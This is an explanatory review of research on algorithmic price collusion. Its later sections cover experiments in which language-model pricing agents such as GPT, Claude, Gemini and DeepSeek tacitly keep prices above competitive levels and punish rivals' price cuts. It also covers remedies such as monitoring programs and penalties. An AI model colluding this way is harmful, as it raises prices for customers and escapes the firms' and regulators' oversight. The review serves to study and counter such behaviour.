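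A more basic objection is that high prices may come from poor learning rather than strategy. As Lee (2026) explains in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Abada and Lambin (2023) showed that programs can appear to collude because they have not experimented enough. Suppose one landlord's program tries a rent of 37.5 in a round when the other happens to try 20. It earns 1,688 instead of the usual 2,500, so the cut appears to lower earnings. If both programs then experiment less and less, the first may never learn that the same cut earns 2,813 when its rival stays at 50.

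In a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak, programs chose how much to produce. Those with no memory of past rounds could not punish rivals, but they held back output even more than those with a memory.

Calvano and colleagues reply that their programs do punish price cuts and that each program's prices are the best, or nearly the best, response to its rival's strategy. They add that firms would quickly drop software that badly failed to maximize profit. But a firm can see that its profit is high without knowing whether it could be higher, so a shared mistake that raises both sellers' profits could last, like the forecasting error that might explain RealPage's rents.

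The distinction doesn't change what customers pay, but it affects how long high prices are likely to last. A rival can cut its price and keep the customers it gains if the programs have failed to experiment, but not if they punish price cuts. The German margins fit punishment better, because algorithms that were bad at competing should have charged high prices at first and lower ones as they improved.

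### Language models as price setters

Language models have already learned from vast amounts of text, including textbooks on competition, so they don't need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to set prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two of them in Calvano's market, each setting prices for one firm. They prompted each model to maximize its firm's long-run profit. They did not suggest avoiding competition, explain how demand worked or mention that the rival was also software.

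*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reports that the main experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4, with 21 runs of 300 rounds for each of two prompts. In each round, a model received the results of the previous 100 rounds and its notes from the last round, then wrote new notes and chose a price. Both prompts asked for long-run profit and differed in only a few lines. The "profit" prompt told the model to avoid anything that would undermine profitability. The "sales" prompt mentioned that a lower price can sell more units and encouraged the model to explore.

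Prices quickly rose above the competitive level with both prompts. They rose further with the profit prompt, and the two firms' combined profit came close to the joint maximum.

Models with the profit prompt also wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an earlier round, replaced a model's notes with ones about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. The model set a substantially higher price than before. The models also tended to raise or lower their prices after the rival did, which fits a pattern of reward and punishment.

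The August 2026 version of the paper reports similar results with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and when demand is noisy or the two firms use different algorithms. Garra's replication with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper Chinese model, found a weaker effect. With the profit prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but about 5% ended above the joint-profit price. With the sales prompt, 29% ended above the competitive price, and the average price was below that level. The prompt's wording affected prices with both models, but the high prices under the sales prompt did not appear with DeepSeek.

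Both prompts describe exactly what the firm wants, so neither is a misspecified objective from the firm's point of view. If two competing firms each tried both prompts and kept the more profitable one, they could reach prices near the level that maximizes their joint profit without anyone having thought about collusion.

### Markets with different models

Competing firms will often use models from different companies. Lee tested such a mix in a version of Calvano's market with four sellers, using the cheapest model from each of four providers and as little reasoning as each allowed. Each market ran 20 times for 200 rounds. Competing sellers would charge 1.33 in this market, and a single owner of all four would charge 2.05.

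| Model used by all four sellers | Profit index |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.24 |
| GPT-5 nano | No gain over competitive profit |

The last row only looks reassuring. GPT's prices drifted above the level that maximizes joint profit and never settled, so the sellers lost customers and profit, as the landlords would at a rent of 66.7.

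Lee found that mixing the models did not reliably lower profits, with no significant difference between mixed and single-model markets overall. Adding Gemini, which started and settled at the highest prices, made markets more collusive than the single-model markets of the two models involved. Adding Claude, which started lower and followed rivals' price cuts, made them less collusive. Two GPT sellers out of four were enough to keep prices from settling in any market.

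In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini kept prices high, but its rivals charged a few cents less, and once the market had settled, it responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. The firm using Gemini would have had reason to want a better pricing tool, while its rivals profited from high prices that their own software had done less to create. A regulator looking for the firm that raised prices first would therefore find one of the firms that gained less.

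Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, find that other differences between sellers matter more. They used versions of DeepSeek-R1, an open model that writes out its reasoning, and varied the number of sellers, the price data each one saw, and whether the prompt told each seller to plan for the long run ("patient") or not ("short-sighted").

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
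|---|---|
| Two patient | 22% |
| Two short-sighted | About 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |
| Two patient, one with a smaller model | 21% |

The landlord example shows why patience matters. Suppose a landlord's rival will answer any cut by charging the competitive rent forever. Keeping the rent at 50 is worth 2,500/(1 − δ). Cutting it is worth 2,813 + δ·2,222/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good if

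δ ≥ (2,813 − 2,500)/(2,813 − 2,222) ≈ 0.53.

A landlord who values a dollar in the next round at less than 53 cents will cut the rent, and a patient rival then has no reason to keep its rent high. Unequal data have a similar effect, because a seller who can't see a rival's past prices may not notice a cut and so fail to punish it.

Some of these results are less general than they appear. The language models and Q-learners competed for only 1,000 rounds, in which an untrained Q-learner would have learned little. Prices fell sharply with four sellers in Keppo's market but not in Lee's, where four copies of Claude or Gemini earned most of the possible extra profit. The number of competitors is therefore a poor predictor of what a particular model will do.

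Pairing a large model with a small one did not weaken coordination. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed, although they took longer to settle than two models of the same size.

### How the model receives data and sets prices

Bichler and colleagues kept the objective much the same but changed how the software used the language model. In one arrangement, the model received a full history of recent prices, including its rival's, and set a price every round. In another that was cheaper to run, it received a summary of its own results and produced probabilities, which ordinary software used to draw prices for the next 25 rounds.

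Two models with access to the full price history kept prices high even though the cheapest seller got every customer. Two models without that history moved towards the competitive price. The full history probably makes it easier for models to recognize and keep a high price. Without it, a model becomes less likely to choose a high price in the next block after that price loses every customer.

The two arrangements could also produce price cycles when they competed. In one variant, the model with the full history set a very high price, and its rival, which could not see that price, learned to price just below the point where it would lose its customers. The first model then occasionally cut its price to win customers before raising it again. Both prices stayed above cost, but the market never settled on a single price.

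A firm could easily switch to the arrangement with higher prices because it seemed more accurate, without changing the prompt or the model. An auditor who checked only the prompt and the model would miss the change that raised prices.

### Attempts to lower prices

Telling a language model not to collude has had mixed results. In Garra's experiment, a warning in the prompt lowered prices but left some above the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues also found that their models responded to such instructions. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, found no reliable improvement from a written ban. In their market, two firms choose how much of two products to make, and they can collude by each specializing in one.

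Outside enforcement worked much better. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues added a separate program that monitored the market for signs of collusion and imposed penalties under published rules. Severe collusion fell from 45 of 90 runs (50%) to 5 of 90 (5.6%). The improvement came from the threat of penalties and the information about them, because the program did not rewrite the firms' decisions.

Garra tested a simpler penalty, which subtracted expected damages from a firm's profit when the firm charged too much. The penalty brought prices under the profit prompt close to the competitive level. In the landlord example, charging 50 instead of 33.3 costs each landlord's 50 tenants about 833 in total but gains the landlord only 278. If a court awarded three times the overcharge, a one-in-nine chance of paying would cancel the gain.

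The regulator in the experiment knows the competitive price, but nobody knows it in most real markets. If the regulator sets the benchmark too low, it will penalize firms whose costs have simply gone up.

An extra seller that entered the market at random had the strongest effect in Garra's experiment, pushing prices below even the competitive level for a market with such a seller. Adding a seller doesn't require anyone to estimate a fair price, but somebody has to supply the goods, and an entrant that kept prices that low might not stay in business.

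Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities test pricing algorithms before firms use them, by simulating a rival's price cut and checking whether the algorithm punishes it. Such a test suits language models fairly well because it is based on behaviour, and their pricing rules aren't written in code that an inspector could read. But the test would have to use the same prompt, price history and schedule as the firm, and probably several kinds of rival.

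### Language models pricing real goods

Companies have started to use language models and other generative AI to set real prices. Fish and colleagues list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods, as examples. Keppo and colleagues report that Delta announced it uses generative AI to set some of its domestic fares, and that Anthropic let its model Claude set prices in a small real shop in an experiment called Project Vend. Because Project Vend involved only one shop, it can't show what happens when several models compete.

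There is still very little evidence on the effects. In January 2026 Keppo and colleagues wrote that these uses were too recent to have produced large-scale public data. The field evidence Lee reviewed that October came from gas stations, online retailers and Amazon sellers, none of them known to use language models. Fish and colleagues cite a finding by Adams and co-authors that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing of any kind. This is consistent with the concern about competition, but a firm can also raise its markup by cutting costs or predicting demand better.

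Real markets differ from the experiments in ways that could make coordination harder. The simulated sellers each have one product, a constant cost and the same few rivals for hundreds of rounds. Real retailers have thousands of products and their costs change, so a rival's lower price might reflect cheaper supplies rather than an attempt to win customers. Some commercial systems also send price changes to an employee for approval.

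The cost of running a model is a smaller obstacle. Garra's experiments cost about $100 in total and included at least 25,000 pricing decisions, so each decision cost less than half a cent. That is too much for a shop that reprices cheap items every minute but trivial for an airline pricing a ticket.

Xianyu is probably a poor place to look for the punishment seen in simulations, because someone selling a used bicycle may never meet the same competitor again. Airlines are more like the simulated sellers, since a few carriers often compete on a route for years and can see each other's fares. If airlines disclosed when they adopted these tools, researchers would not have to guess which carriers use them. They could then compare routes where every carrier uses one with routes where only some do, as Assad and colleagues did with gas stations.
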